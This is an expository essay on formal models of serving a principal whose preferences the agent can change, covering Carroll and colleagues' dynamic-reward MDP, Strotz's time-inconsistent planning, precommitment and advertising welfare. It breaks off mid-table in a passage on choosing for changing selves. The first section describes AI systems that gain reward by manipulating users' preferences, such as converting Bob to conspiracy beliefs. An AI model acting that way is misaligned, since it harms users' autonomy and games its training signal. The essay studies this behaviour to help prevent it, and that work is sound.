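# Formal models of serving a principal whose future preferences the agent can influence

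## What does it mean to serve someone whose wishes you can change?

An assistant can make the person it serves more satisfied by doing what the person wants, or by getting the person to want what it does. Human helpers have always been able to do both. Teachers and doctors often change people's wishes, and sometimes people go to them for exactly that. The issue has become more pressing with AI because designers train recommender systems and chatbots on signs of satisfaction such as clicks and ratings, and changing a person's tastes can raise those numbers just as good service can.

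Economists and philosophers have studied a one-person version of this problem since the 1950s, in which someone makes plans knowing that their tastes will change. AI researchers have studied a two-party version, in which an agent acts on behalf of a principal, whose wishes set the goal, and may change those wishes by acting.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who asks her AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to forget this and order fast food. Even if Alice changed her mind on her own, the assistant faces a hard choice between her earlier and later wishes. But perhaps the assistant caused the change, having learned in training that soothing her worries about health leaves her happier than nagging does. She stops worrying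 and ends up content with a diet that would have horrified her at the start.

### From one reward function to many

The standard model of an agent that acts step by step is the Markov decision process, or MDP, which *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) credits to Richard Bellman and Ronald Howard. It consists of a set of states $S$ (the situations that can arise), a set of actions $A$, a transition function $T(s' \mid s, a)$, which gives the probability of landing in state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$, and a reward function $R(s, a, s')$, which gives a number to that step. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, whatever path led there. A policy, written $\pi$, is a rule for choosing actions. The agent's task is to find the policy with the highest expected total reward over some number of steps $H$, the horizon:

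$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})\right]$$

In a game, the reward $R$ can simply be the score. When an agent is supposed to serve a person, the designer has to base $R$ on that person's wishes, and designers usually treat those wishes as one function that never changes. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025), for instance, assumes a single ground-truth reward function behind the preferences people express. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a model on people's judgements of its output.) Assistance games, the subject of *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (2024), add uncertainty. The human and the assistant share one reward function, but only the human knows it, so the assistant has to learn it. The function still stays fixed while the assistant learns.

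Carroll and colleagues drop that assumption. Their Dynamic Reward MDP (DR-MDP) adds a set $\Theta$ of possible preference states. A preference state θ is everything about the principal at a given time that affects how they evaluate what happens, including tastes, values, beliefs and moods. The transition function becomes $T(s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1} \mid s_t, \theta_t, a_t)$, so a single action can change both the world and the principal. A family of reward functions, one $R_\theta$ for each θ, replaces the single reward function.

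Each $R_\theta$ scores every possible step, including steps taken while the principal is in a different preference state. For example, a sober man can have firm views on what his friends should do with his car keys when he is drunk, and he may have different views once he is drunk. In the model, the agent also knows every reward function and how its actions change θ. No real system has that much information, but the assumption rules out ignorance about the principal as the source of any remaining difficulty.

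### Bob and the conspiracy theories

The main example in the paper is a man called Bob. At each step an AI system can show him conspiracy theories or do nothing. The outside world has only one state, so the only thing that ever changes is Bob. If the system shows him the content, he is a conspiracy theorist at the next step ($\theta_{\text{influenced}}$) and wants more of it. If the system does nothing, he is his ordinary self at the next step ($\theta_{\text{natural}}$) and wants none. Carroll and colleagues write out the full payoffs in their appendix, for a second example with identical mathematics:

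| Who evaluates the step | System does nothing | System shows conspiracy content |
|---|---|---|
| Bob in $\theta_{\text{natural}}$ | 10 | −100 |
| Bob in $\theta_{\text{influenced}}$ | −100 | 100 |

Bob starts out in $\theta_{\text{natural}}$. Suppose the system shows him conspiracy content at every step, and each showing gets the score Bob gives it at the time. The first showing scores −100 and converts him, so every later one scores +100. Doing nothing would score 10 per step. Over two steps, inaction wins by 20 to 0. Over three, converting Bob wins by 100 to 30, and its lead grows by 90 with each further step. Adding up the scores this way is only one of several objectives a designer could choose, but it is a familiar one, and over three or more steps it favours turning Bob into someone he does not want to be.

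Now suppose one version of Bob scores all three steps, whatever state he is in when they happen. Natural Bob gives 30 to a policy that never shows him the content and −300 to one that always does. Influenced Bob gives −300 to the first policy and 300 to the second. A policy is optimal with respect to θ if it has the highest expected total reward under $R_\theta$, and a DR-MDP is *normatively ambiguous* if no policy is optimal with respect to every reachable θ. Bob's case is ambiguous at any horizon, because each showing lowers natural Bob's total by 110 points compared with inaction and raises influenced Bob's by 200. Natural Bob therefore wants the system never to show the content, while influenced Bob wants it always to.

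Reward functions can differ a good deal without creating an ambiguity. In another example from the paper, the principal gives 5 to inaction and 0 to influence while in one preference state, and 25 to inaction and 20 to influence while in the other. All the numbers differ, but both functions rank inaction first, and a policy of never influencing the principal is optimal for both. The definition also counts only reachable preference states, meaning those that at least one policy has some chance of bringing about. The preferences of the wiser, better-informed man Bob might hope to become therefore don't count unless the system could turn Bob into him.

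One might object that −100 is far too mild. If becoming a conspiracy theorist would ruin Bob's life, natural Bob should score the first showing much lower, and lower still the longer he will have to live with the result. (Over ten steps, inaction has the higher running total only if he scores the first showing below −800.) Carroll and colleagues reply that this amounts to strategic voting. Natural Bob would be setting his score to beat influenced Bob's, influenced Bob could raise his own in response, and the two could go on adjusting forever. They chose values that a person in each state might plausibly report. The reply seems right about the escalation, but it doesn't address a weakness in the running total, which adds a −100 and a +100 from two different frames of mind when nothing guarantees that a point is worth the same in both.

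### Influence, and the incentive to exert it

To say that the system influenced Bob, one has to know how he would have developed without it. Carroll and colleagues take as their baseline the inaction policy, $\pi_{\text{noop}}$, which always takes a do-nothing action. Under that policy the principal passes through some sequence of preference states $\xi^\theta = (\theta_0, \dots, \theta_{H-1})$, and each possible sequence has a probability. A policy $\pi$ influences the principal if it makes those probabilities different:

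$$\mathbb{P}(\xi^\theta \mid \pi) \neq \mathbb{P}(\xi^\theta \mid \pi_{\text{noop}})$$

An objective creates an incentive to influence if *every* policy that is optimal by that objective influences the principal. If the agent does nothing, Bob is certain to stay in $\theta_{\text{natural}}$, so converting him counts as influence. Over three steps, the only policy that maximises his running total converts him, so the incentive exists. Over two steps, the best policy is to leave him alone, so there is no incentive. If even one optimal policy leaves the principal's development untouched, this definition finds no incentive, although an agent might still learn an optimal policy that influences the principal.

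Influence in this sense is a neutral term. A tutor who gives a pupil a taste for mathematics influences the pupil, and a system influences people if it keeps their preferences the same when they would have changed on their own. Manipulation is narrower, and its definitions vary. It usually means influence that the agent has an incentive to exert and that bypasses the principal's judgement, and the formula above does not represent that judgement.

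The agent need not gain from the change either. Carroll and colleagues imagine an agent rewarded only for acting as randomly as possible. If its random behaviour happens to shift the principal's preferences, they say the objective creates an incentive to influence. Researchers who work with causal diagrams would call the shift an accidental side effect. Carroll and colleagues prefer their broader definition because they doubt that accidental influence is generally harmless.

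Inaction is easy to identify in Bob's case but harder elsewhere. A news feed, for example, has to show something. In their clickbait example, Carroll and colleagues treat serving ordinary news as doing nothing, and they call that choice somewhat arbitrary. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) keeps a baseline but measures how far a principal has moved from it, as the distance between the preference states expected under the system's policy and those expected under a reference policy. On that account, the appropriate reference varies with a person's culture and stage of development.

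### Changed preferences, changed beliefs, corrupted feedback

A single preference state can represent either a new taste or new beliefs, which most people would keep apart. Bob may want more of the same because his tastes have changed, or because he has acquired false beliefs that lead him to want it. It is realistic enough that he could acquire such beliefs. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) reports three preregistered studies in which participants had a text conversation with a language model. The main result, stated in the title, concerns what people believed and leaves open whether they then wanted more such conversations. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) reports both kinds of change. The paper says that the personality a company gives its assistant can create future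 demand for AI companionship, which is a change of preference, and can also alter what users believe about AI consciousness.

If only Bob's beliefs have changed, a designer could in principle score each step as Bob would score it under correct beliefs, so that the system would gain nothing by deceiving him. This doesn't work for a change in his tastes, because there is no correct taste to score by. Carroll and colleagues think that a change of belief about the world should generally not count as a change of reward function, but they leave beliefs inside θ for a practical reason. They define a principal's reward function as whatever the best available learning method would infer about that person at that moment, and current methods do not separate what people want from what they believe or how they feel. For example, if a man turns down breakfast because he has just eaten, a crude method will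 record a change in taste.

Corrupting feedback is different from changing preferences. An agent corrupts feedback when it leaves the principal's wishes alone but breaks the link between them and the signal it learns from, for instance by altering the log of Bob's ratings or tricking him into pressing "like". The log is then wrong about what Bob wants. If the agent has instead made Bob want conspiracy videos, the log is accurate. Better measurement therefore helps with corrupted feedback but not with changed preferences. Some cases fit either description, such as a feed that manipulates its users' moods to collect more likes.

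### Why the mathematics does not choose between the two Bobs

Adding Bob's preferences to the state and writing a single reward function over pairs $(s, \theta)$, instead of building a new model, still leaves open which of his evaluations should count. When Bob is shown the first conspiracy video, he starts the step in $\theta_{\text{natural}}$ and ends it in $\theta_{\text{influenced}}$, and the function must give that step one number. Bob would rate the step −100 by his initial preferences and +100 by his later ones, so choosing the number means deciding which evaluation counts.

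Carroll and colleagues point out that scoring each step by the θ that holds when the step begins is a substantive choice, not just a convention. It produces the same running total that favoured converting Bob, and they have a second case against it. The principal in the earlier example scores inaction 5 and influence 0 in one preference state, and 25 and 20 in the other. Inaction puts this person in the low-scoring state and influence puts them in the high-scoring one. An agent that maximises the running total will therefore influence them at every step except the last, although never influencing them is optimal under both reward functions.

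They also prove that an ordinary MDP can reproduce any DR-MDP once someone has chosen a rule $U$ that scores a complete history of states, preference states and actions. In this MDP, the state is the whole history so far, and the reward is zero at every step until the last, when it equals the value of $U$ for the finished history. Exactly the same policies are optimal in both models. The designer still has to choose $U$ by some other means.

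An example in the appendix suggests that the designer cannot determine the right $U$ from the payoffs alone. Diana is on the couch, tired and doomscrolling, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to work out or leave her alone. When tired, she assigns −100 to a nudge and 10 to inaction. A nudge energises her, and she then assigns 100 to nudges and −100 to inaction, even for hypothetical moments when she is tired and would not want to be nudged. The four payoffs and the transitions between states are the same as Bob's. Yet many people who would want to protect Bob from his recommender would be glad to have Diana's trainer.

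If it is right to side with natural Bob and with energised Diana, no objective that depends only on the mathematical structure can behave correctly in both cases. That premise is open to question. Carroll and colleagues mark constant nudging as hard to assess, since Diana may be entitled to her evening on the couch. One can also object that a model in which Bob and Diana look the same omits whatever makes them different, and that the designer should add it. An obvious candidate is how the principal feels about being changed. In a DR-MDP, the reward functions score what happens in the world and have no separate term for changing θ, so Bob's −100 could express dislike of the videos or dislike of what they would do to him.

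Carroll and colleagues accept that their argument relies partly on an incomplete specification, and they suggest letting reward functions also evaluate changes in the reward function. But they doubt that anyone could elicit everything relevant from real people. The objection that the specification is incomplete works for the two toy cases, because a designer who knows the stories can write a separate objective for each. It is less useful to the designer of a social media feed, where every item may slightly shift somebody's hobbies, travel plans or politics, and nobody has written down which of those shifts resemble Bob's and which resemble Diana's.

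## How do people plan when they know their own tastes will change?

A person can face Bob's conflict without any recommender. Someone may resolve in January to save money, know that by March they will want to spend it, and have to decide in January what to do about that. Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, gave this problem the form that economists still use. Strotz imagines a person with a fixed stock of wealth to use up over a period of length $T$. At date $\tau$ the person ranks spending plans by

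$$\Phi_\tau=\int_0^T \lambda(t-\tau)\,u[C(t),t]\,dt$$

where $C(t)$ is spending at date $t$, $u$ is the enjoyment it brings, and $\lambda$ is the discount function, which gives the weight of enjoyment at each distance from the present. As time passes, $\tau$ moves forward and the weights move with it. In the terms of the last section, each date has its own preference state, and the changes come on a schedule that the person could in principle foresee.

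### Why tomorrow's self may reject today's best plan

Suppose someone has \$120 to spend over three months. They give the current month a weight of 1 and every later month a weight of ½. Their utility is logarithmic, so it is best to divide the money in proportion to the weights. In month 1, the best plan is to spend \$60, then \$30, then \$30. When month 2 arrives, \$60 remains, but month 2 now has a weight of 1 and month 3 a weight of ½, so the best division is \$40 and \$20. The person has learned nothing new and rejects the old plan only because month 2 has become the present.

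The conflict disappears if the weights shrink by the same proportion with each period of delay, so that $\lambda(t)=k^t$ for some constant $k$. Economists call this exponential discounting. Seen from date $\tau$, the weight of date $t$ relative to date $s$ is

$$\frac{k^{t-\tau}}{k^{s-\tau}}=k^{t-s}$$

and $\tau$ has dropped out. With $k=0.9$, months 2 and 3 have weights of 0.9 and 0.81 when seen from month 1, and 1 and 0.9 when seen from month 2. The ratio is the same, so the person divides the remaining money as planned. Impatience alone therefore doesn't cause the conflict. Someone with $k=0.1$ cares very little about next month and still never revises a plan.

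Strotz also proved the converse: if weights depend only on distance from the present, no other discount function keeps plans consistent. Weights that depend on the calendar date can also keep plans consistent. For example, a person can consistently look forward to champagne on their birthday more than on other days, because the birthday's weight relative to other days doesn't change as it approaches. Tyson (2006), in *Management of a Capital Stock by Strotz's Naive Planner*, states the general condition that the weight of date $s$ at date $t$ must take the form $\sigma(s)/\sigma(t)$, for some function $\sigma$ of the calendar date.

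Strotz saw no reason to expect people to be born with exponential weights, and described three things that can happen to those without them. The first is that they may not notice the conflict. Later economists call these people naive planners. They choose the plan that is best at the time and expect to keep to it. In the example above, the naive planner intends to leave 30 for month 3 but leaves only 20.

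Someone who notices that their tastes will change can precommit, restricting their later options so that a later self cannot depart from today's plan. Strotz takes his epigraph from the *Odyssey*, where Ulysses tells his crew to bind him before their ship passes the Sirens. Strotz also had his own academic salary paid over twelve months instead of nine, although he could have used the interest, and he suspected that people joined low-interest savings schemes for similar reasons. Schelling (1980) discusses one such scheme, the "Christmas saving" accounts that banks offered to people who were poor at saving. People can also precommit by attaching a penalty to a later choice. *Addiction, Cognition, and the Visceral Brain* gives the example of disulfiram, a drug that makes people feel ill if they then drink alcohol.

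Without such a device, the person can still predict what their later selves will do and choose the best plan among those they will carry out. Strotz called this consistent planning, and economists now call someone who does it a sophisticated planner.

### Four Saturdays at the cinema

One might expect the sophisticated planner always to do better than the naive one. O'Donoghue and Rabin, in *Doing It Now or Later* (1999), show otherwise with a very small example. Someone has a coupon for one film and four Saturdays on which to use it. The films, in order of showing, are worth 3, 5, 8 and 13. The person has a present bias of one half, meaning that they count a film they see today at full value and any later film at half. On each Saturday they compare today's film with what they expect to get by waiting:

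| Saturday | Today's film | Value of waiting, naive planner | Value of waiting, sophisticated planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 6.5 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 5 | 6.5 | 4 |
| 3 | 8 | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| 4 | 13 | none | none |

The naive planner expects to wait for the last film, which they value at 6.5 in advance, so they skip the first two Saturdays. On the third, they value that day's film at 8 and the last film still at 6.5, so they use the coupon.

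The sophisticated planner correctly predicts their own future choices and reasons backwards from them. On the third Saturday they would take the film worth 8. On the second Saturday, waiting for that film is worth only 4 to them, so they would take the 5. On the first Saturday, waiting is therefore worth only 2.5, so they take the 3, the worst film on the programme.

On the first Saturday, a sophisticated planner values the last film at 6.5 but is about to settle for one worth 3. If they could precommit to waiting, they would do so and see the film worth 13. A naive planner has the same tastes but sees no use for precommitment because they expect to wait anyway.

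Foresight does help when the unpleasant part comes first. In a companion example, the person must write a report on one of the four Saturdays and miss that day's film. The naive planner keeps putting it off, because they count a later loss at half its value, and finally misses the film worth 13. The sophisticated planner foresees on the second Saturday that if they delay again, they won't write the report until the fourth. They compare a loss of 5 now with 6.5 (half of 13) later, and write the report. On the first Saturday they can safely wait a week, since they know they will write it on the second. Precommitting on the first Saturday wouldn't improve on this, because a loss of 5 next week, which they count as 2.5, is the least bad of their four options.

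O'Donoghue and Rabin prove that these are not freak cases. Even a slight present bias can do severe harm to sophisticated planners when the reward is immediate, and to naive planners when the cost is immediate. (They measure harm by giving all periods equal weight, which already takes a position on whose evaluation counts, the subject of the next section.)

People seem to be a mixture of sophisticated and naive. The market for commitment devices is evidence of some sophistication, though Tyson points out that a pension plan that locks money away often comes with a tax break or an employer's contribution, and people may join for those. People who repeatedly fail to quit smoking while predicting that they will manage it tomorrow are evidence of naivety. Shefrin (2025), in *Changing Utility Functions and Two-System Economic Models*, doubts that either kind of planner describes how people decide,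 and argues that the evidence favours a model in which a deliberate system and an automatic one compete at the same moment. Shefrin helped to invent such a model, but the complaint that few people reason backwards through their own future choices seems fair.

### A game between successive selves

The sophisticated planner reasons backward, as game theorists do to solve a game in which players move in turn. Robert Pollak made this connection in 1968. In Shefrin's account, the game has one player for each date. Each player has that date's preferences, inherits whatever wealth the earlier players left, and decides how much to spend. A consistent plan is an equilibrium of this game, in which each player's choice is the best available given how all later players will respond.

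Strotz had proposed a simpler solution, in which the planner replaces their true discount function with the exponential one that matches it at the present moment, so that only today's rate of discounting matters. Pollak used the case of logarithmic utility to show that this is wrong, because the amount a sophisticated planner spends today depends on how they weight the whole remaining future.

His case has another odd feature, which the \$120 example shares. A sophisticated planner in month 1 knows that the month-2 self will spend two thirds of whatever remains, and so chooses $c_1$ to maximise

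$$\ln c_1+\tfrac12\ln\!\left[\tfrac23(120-c_1)\right]+\tfrac12\ln\!\left[\tfrac13(120-c_1)\right]$$

The fractions $\tfrac23$ and $\tfrac13$ only add a constant to this sum, so the best choice is still 60. The sophisticated planner spends 60, 40 and 20, as the naive one does, and differs only in not being surprised. Selden and Wei (2015), in *Changing Tastes and Effective Consistency*, find a wider class of preferences for which the two plans coincide and a single unchanging utility function would also produce them. Here, an observer could explain the spending perfectly by supposing that the person had always weighted the three months 3 : 2 : 1, even though the person never had those weights. This is a problem for anyone trying to infer a person's preferences from their behaviour, which is the aim of most of the learning methods used in AI.

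The equilibrium can also be worse for every player than another plan. The selves in all three months would prefer spending 59, 39 and 22 to spending 60, 40 and 20. Each self would accept a small cut if the others were sure to accept theirs, but once the month-2 self has the extra dollar, it would rather spend most of it. Shefrin proves that such an improvement always exists under hyperbolic discounting, where the discount rate falls as the delay grows.

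In some games of this kind, the planner has no best plan. Bezalel Peleg and Menahem Yaari published the original example in 1973, and Gul and Pesendorfer (2005), in *The Revealed Preference Theory of Changing Tastes*, give a version with simple numbers. It has four periods, a present bias of one half, and utility equal to the amount consumed.

- In period 1, the person picks a number $\gamma$ between 0.4 and 0.8 and consumes $1-\gamma$.
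- In period 2, they either consume 0.4 and secure 1 for each of the last two periods, or consume 1 and leave the period-3 self a choice.
- That choice in period 3 is between $\gamma$ at once with nothing afterwards, and nothing at once with 1 in period 4.

The period-3 self counts the later 1 as ½, so it takes $\gamma$ if $\gamma$ is above 0.5 and waits if it is below. For the period-2 self, the secure option is worth $0.4+\tfrac12(1+1)=1.4$. Leaving the choice open is worth 1.5 if the period-3 self will wait, but no more than 1.4 if it will take $\gamma$. The period-2 self therefore chooses the secure option when $\gamma$ is above 0.5 and leaves the choice open when it is below.

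The period-1 self values the safe course at $2.2-\gamma$ and the other at $2-\gamma$. It wants $\gamma$ to be just large enough to deter the period-2 self from the other course. A $\gamma$ of 0.51 gives 1.69, and 0.501 gives 1.699. At exactly 0.5 the period-3 self is indifferent, and if it settles the tie as the period-2 self would like, the period-1 self gets only 1.5. In that case the period-1 self has no best choice, because it can improve on any $\gamma$ above 0.5 by moving closer to 0.5, and the best choice below 0.5, which is 0.4, gives only 1.6.

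This problem is mild in practice. If money comes in whole cents, a best choice exists, and the person who picks 0.501 loses almost nothing. It is more serious for the theory, because Gul and Pesendorfer prove that when people can choose any amount and small stakes are enough to produce reversals, such problems exist whenever there are more than three periods. Breaking the tie at 0.5 the other way would fix this example, but they note that any rule based only on past consumption would fail in some other example. Peleg and Yaari's own remedy lets a later self's behaviour depend on which options the earlier selves had. Steven Goldman later proved that an equilibrium exists under quite general conditions if later selves can break ties so as to punish earlier ones. Gul and Pesendorfer object that under remedies that rely on past options, a tiny change in the options can still produce a jump in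 behaviour.

Their alternative drops the assumption that tastes change. A person has one lasting ranking $U$ and also feels temptation, measured by $V$. Resisting temptation has a cost, equal to the gap between the most tempting option and the one they choose. For a single choice from a menu $z$, the menu's value is

$$W(z)=\max_{x\in z}\Big\{U(x)-\big[\max_{y\in z}V(y)-V(x)\big]\Big\}$$

For the third Saturday at the cinema, let $U$ be the films' full values, 8 and 13, and let $V$ be $\alpha$ times their values to the present-biased self, which are 8 and 6.5. Waiting is then worth $13-1.5\alpha$, and giving in is worth 8. The person waits if $\alpha$ is below about 3.3 and gives in if it is above. The value of the menu changes without jumps as the numbers change, so the problem with ties doesn't arise.

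With a large enough $\alpha$, a person of this kind makes the same choices as Strotz's consistent planner in any finite set of decisions. We therefore cannot tell from any finite record of choices whether someone who buys a commitment device has tastes that will change or has stable tastes and dreads temptation. In Strotz's account, the buyer overrules a later self who would choose differently, whereas in Gul and Pesendorfer's, the buyer is glad at every date to have the temptation out of reach.

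### When the act changes the taste

In the cinema example, the person's preferences change because time passes, and the third Saturday becomes the present whatever he does. In Peter Hammond's 1976 example of a potential addict, the person changes his own tastes by acting. He can refuse a drug or try it, and if he tries it he can then stop or carry on. Beforehand, he ranks trying it and stopping first, never trying it second and addiction last. Once he has tried it, he ranks addiction first, stopping second and never having tried it last.

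The naive planner tries the drug, intending to stop, and becomes an addict. The sophisticated planner sees that he would not stop, compares addiction with abstinence, and never tries it. A planner who can precommit, perhaps by arranging that nobody will sell him a second dose, tries it once and stops, which was his first choice.

If addiction were impossible, the sophisticated planner would try the drug. He abstains only because addiction is a third option, though he doesn't choose it in either case. No single ranking of the three outcomes produces both choices. Shefrin uses the decision tree to draw Hammond's general conclusion that a sophisticated planner who would like to precommit does not behave as though he were maximising any one set of preferences.

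Shefrin also observes that both of the man's rankings put trying the drug and stopping above abstinence. This agreement is a weaker argument for precommitment in the addict's case than in the cinema-goer's, because the man acquires the second ranking only by taking the drug. If he abstains, there is no later self who regrets the missed experience. Counting that self's preference for trying means consulting someone whom the decision would create, much as the recommender would create influenced Bob.

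Tastes can also change gradually. In Yaari's 1977 model, a person eats a cake, and their discount rate rises by the amount they eat. A naive eater always finishes sooner than planned, however often they revise the plan. A sophisticated eater, who foresees the change, may make the cake last longer than it would under the plan they would have chosen to precommit to. Shefrin constructs a case in which this happens because eating slightly too much would set off a sharp rise in impatience, so the sophisticated eater holds back.

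### Keeping to a plan by resolve

Precommitment requires an external device, such as a rope, a bank or a pill. In work published in 1990, Edward McClennen defended another way to get the same result, which he called resolute choice. A resolute planner adopts a plan and later carries it out, even though their tastes now favour something else and nothing stops them from changing course. Selden and Wei formally define a plan as resolute if the person does not modify the remaining part of it even when their tastes change. For example, the resolute cinema-goer skips the film worth 8 and sees the one worth 13, and the resolute experimenter tries the drug once and stops.

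This is attractive because the planner gets the benefit of binding themselves without having to find or pay for a device. But on the third Saturday the cinema-goer prefers the film showing that day, and it is hard to say why they should pass it up. Strotz had already rejected the obvious answer, that the plan was once the best one. He wrote that following a plan merely for that reason is not rational if it isn't the best one now.

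A defender can reply that the later self also gains from being resolute. The man who has tried the drug ranks "try and stop" above "never try", and he would never have tried it if he hadn't expected to be resolute. This explains why he might be glad to be resolute, but it gives him no reason to stop, because he has already had the experience and now prefers continuing to stopping.

A more promising reply applies to choices that recur. According to *Intertemporal bargaining in addiction* (2013), much self-control works because people treat each choice as a test case for what they can expect of themselves later. Suppose the cinema-goer will get a second coupon next month and, on the third Saturday, believes they will make the same choice both times. Giving in both times is worth $8+\tfrac12(8)=12$, while holding out both times is worth $\tfrac12(13)+\tfrac12(13)=13$, so a single repetition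 gives them a reason to wait even with their present tastes.

The strength of this reason depends on whether today's choice affects later ones or is only a sign of them, and the reason disappears if the person can persuade themselves that today is an exception. It doesn't help the potential addict once he has tried the drug, because he no longer wants the future abstinence that his restraint would protect. Resolve seems most credible when the act leaves the later self with some of the earlier self's aims.

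### What commitment costs when the later self has learned something

The discussion so far has assumed that the later self knows nothing the earlier one didn't. Without that assumption, precommitment looks much less attractive. Strotz thought people don't bind themselves more often because they are uncertain about their future tastes and opportunities. This uncertainty also makes people willing to pay to keep options open, and he considered this "of overwhelming importance" for the details of later behaviour. The formal models tend to leave it out. Strotz's own model assumes certainty, and Gul and Pesendorfer explicitly rule out the preference for flexibility that David Kreps had described in 1979, where a person values having two options more than having either one alone.

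Suppose that in the cinema example, reviews of the last film come out on the third Saturday, and there is an even chance that it turns out to be worth 2 instead of 13. A person who committed at the start to seeing it gets 7.5 on average. Someone who had only blocked the first two Saturdays would see the film worth 8, whatever the reviews said. This looser commitment is now slightly better, whereas in the original example, without the reviews, it was worse, giving 8 instead of 13. Having no commitment is worse than either, since the sophisticated planner would still use the coupon on the first Saturday and get 3.

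The best arrangement would hold the person to the last film if the reviews are good and release the person if the reviews are bad, which is worth 10.5 on average. But it needs someone who can tell whether the reviews are good or bad. On the third Saturday the person wants the film worth 8 in either case, and so has a motive to report bad reviews. A friend holding the coupon could check, because reviews are public. If the person has learned something private, such as how a medicine makes them feel, the friend has only their word for it, and may not be able to tell whether a request comes from experience or from craving.

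Ulysses dealt with this by telling his crew to ignore him completely and to tighten the ropes if he begged for release. That was sensible because he knew that anything he said within earshot of the Sirens would be worthless. It would have been a bad instruction if he had also been the only one on board who could see the rocks, because the crew would have ignored his warnings too. An AI assistant asked to enforce a commitment, as Alice asked hers to refuse her later requests for fast food, would also have to judge whether a plea was one to ignore or a warning it needed to hear.

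Commitment can also serve the impatient self. Someone who borrows for an evening's pleasure and cannot default has bound their later selves as firmly as someone who signs a savings contract, and Strotz counts the debtor as precommitting too. Commitment prevents a change of plan whether or not the self who made the plan was the wiser one.

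## By which preferences should a choice be judged when it changes the chooser?

We need a standard to call one of a person's selves wiser than another, but the obvious standard, the person's own preferences, differs between the two selves. Economists faced this problem when they asked whether advertising benefits the people it persuades. If a campaign makes people want a product more, they buy more of it and pay more for it, and we can value what they get by their tastes before or after the campaign.

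In *Advertising and Welfare*, Dixit and Norman (1976) judged advertising by consumers' preferences before a campaign and, separately, by their preferences after it, and looked for conclusions that hold either way. Goddard (1996), in *Advertising and Consumer Welfare*, explains that they never mixed the two because the demand curves before and after a campaign come from different utility functions, so the difference between them does not measure a change in welfare.

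Suppose a monopolist makes an item for \$2. There are a hundred potential buyers, who each want at most one, and the most they would pay ranges evenly from \$0 to \$10. The most profitable price is \$6, at which 40 people buy. An advertising campaign then raises the most each person would pay by 10%. The most profitable price becomes \$6.50, sales rise to just under 41, and profit rises by about \$24 before the cost of the campaign.

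Of that \$24, \$20 comes from the 40 people who were buying anyway and now pay 50 cents more. The firm gains what they lose, so society gains nothing. The only other change is the extra sale, whose value exceeds its production cost by \$3.60 under the old tastes and \$4.14 under the new ones. If the campaign costs \$15, the firm gains \$9 overall and society loses about \$11 under either set of tastes.

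Bagwell (2003), in *The Economic Analysis of Advertising*, gives the general formula for a small campaign that raises the price:

$$\Delta W \approx \Delta\Pi - Q_0\,\Delta P$$

Here $\Delta W$ is the change in welfare, $\Delta\Pi$ the change in profit after paying for the campaign, $Q_0$ the quantity sold beforehand and $\Delta P$ the rise in price. The formula is the same for both sets of tastes because they differ only in the value they place on the extra units, and a small campaign sells few of those. A monopolist keeps advertising until a little more would add nothing to profit. At that point $\Delta\Pi$ is zero, so slightly less advertising would raise welfare by either standard. Dixit and Norman found that competition between several firms strengthens the case that there is too much advertising.

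### The replies, and a model in which tastes stay fixed

Shapiro (1980), in *Advertising and Welfare*, a comment on the original paper, objects that the result depends on a hidden assumption that the right people were buying before the campaign, judged by their tastes after it. That holds in the example above, where everyone's interest rises in proportion. Suppose instead that the campaign leaves the original hundred unmoved and convinces ten other people, who had no interest in the item, that it is worth \$9. The best price again rises to \$6.50. Five of the old buyers drop out, the ten newcomers buy, and profit rises by \$42.50 before the cost of the campaign.

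Judged by the new tastes, society gains \$48.75, more than the firm does, because the ten newcomers had been going without something they value at \$9. Judged by the old tastes, society loses \$41.25, because the newcomers are buying something worthless to them. The two standards now disagree, so Dixit and Norman's method is inconclusive. The new tastes seem the right standard if the newcomers had simply never heard of the item, and the old tastes seem better if the campaign talked them into wanting it, but the sales data would be the same in both cases.

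Franklin Fisher and John McGowan, whose reply Bagwell also reports, thought it wrong to hold tastes fixed. They argued that buyers may enjoy a product more after it is advertised, perhaps because it brings them prestige, and that this enjoyment should count. In the first example, the gap between what buyers would be willing to pay and what they do pay grows from \$80 to \$92. Adding this \$12 gain to the firm's \$24 profit from the campaign makes the campaign worth \$36 to society. Because the firm receives only the \$24, it would advertise too little.

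In *A Simple Theory of Advertising as a Good or Bad*, Becker and Murphy (1993) treat an advertisement as one more thing that people consume. Each person has a single, stable utility function $U(A, X, Y)$ over advertisements $A$, the advertised product $X$ and everything else $Y$, and seeing more advertisements makes an extra unit of the product more valuable to them. Since preferences never change in this model, there is no need to decide which ones to judge a choice by.

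An advertisement is still bad in this model if people would have to be paid to see it. *Becker and Murphy on advertising* (Quiggin, 2006) concludes that most advertising is bad by this standard. It also points out that an advertisement can raise demand by making people discontented with what they own. Suppose a woman rates her old shoes at 10 and a new pair at 12. After the advertisement, she rates the old pair at 5 and the new pair at 11. She will now pay much more for new shoes, so the seller profits, but she is worse off whichever pair she wears.

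The payment test would expose this if she could turn the advertisement down, but, as Bagwell notes, an advertisement on the side of a passing bus is hard to avoid. The 10 and the 5 also may not belong on one scale. If the advertisement changed her standards, then a function that compares her contentment before and after relies on an assumption about how the two standards relate, and her choices between pairs of shoes cannot show whether that assumption is correct.

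### Judging by the self who chooses

Some choices change how people judge their whole lives. Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, describes Aneri, who has been offered a job with the police and one as a conservation officer with her local council. She likes some freedom to direct her own work. The conservation job offers a little of that and the police job very little. But people's values tend to adjust to their jobs, and Aneri expects that police training would teach her to value conformity more. Police work would then suit her slightly better than conservation work suits her now. Suppose that her values will stay as they are if she takes the conservation job, and that her ratings are as follows.

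| Who judges | Conservation job | Police job |
|---|---|---|
| Aneri with her present values | 8 | 3 |
| Aneri after police training | 4 | 9 |

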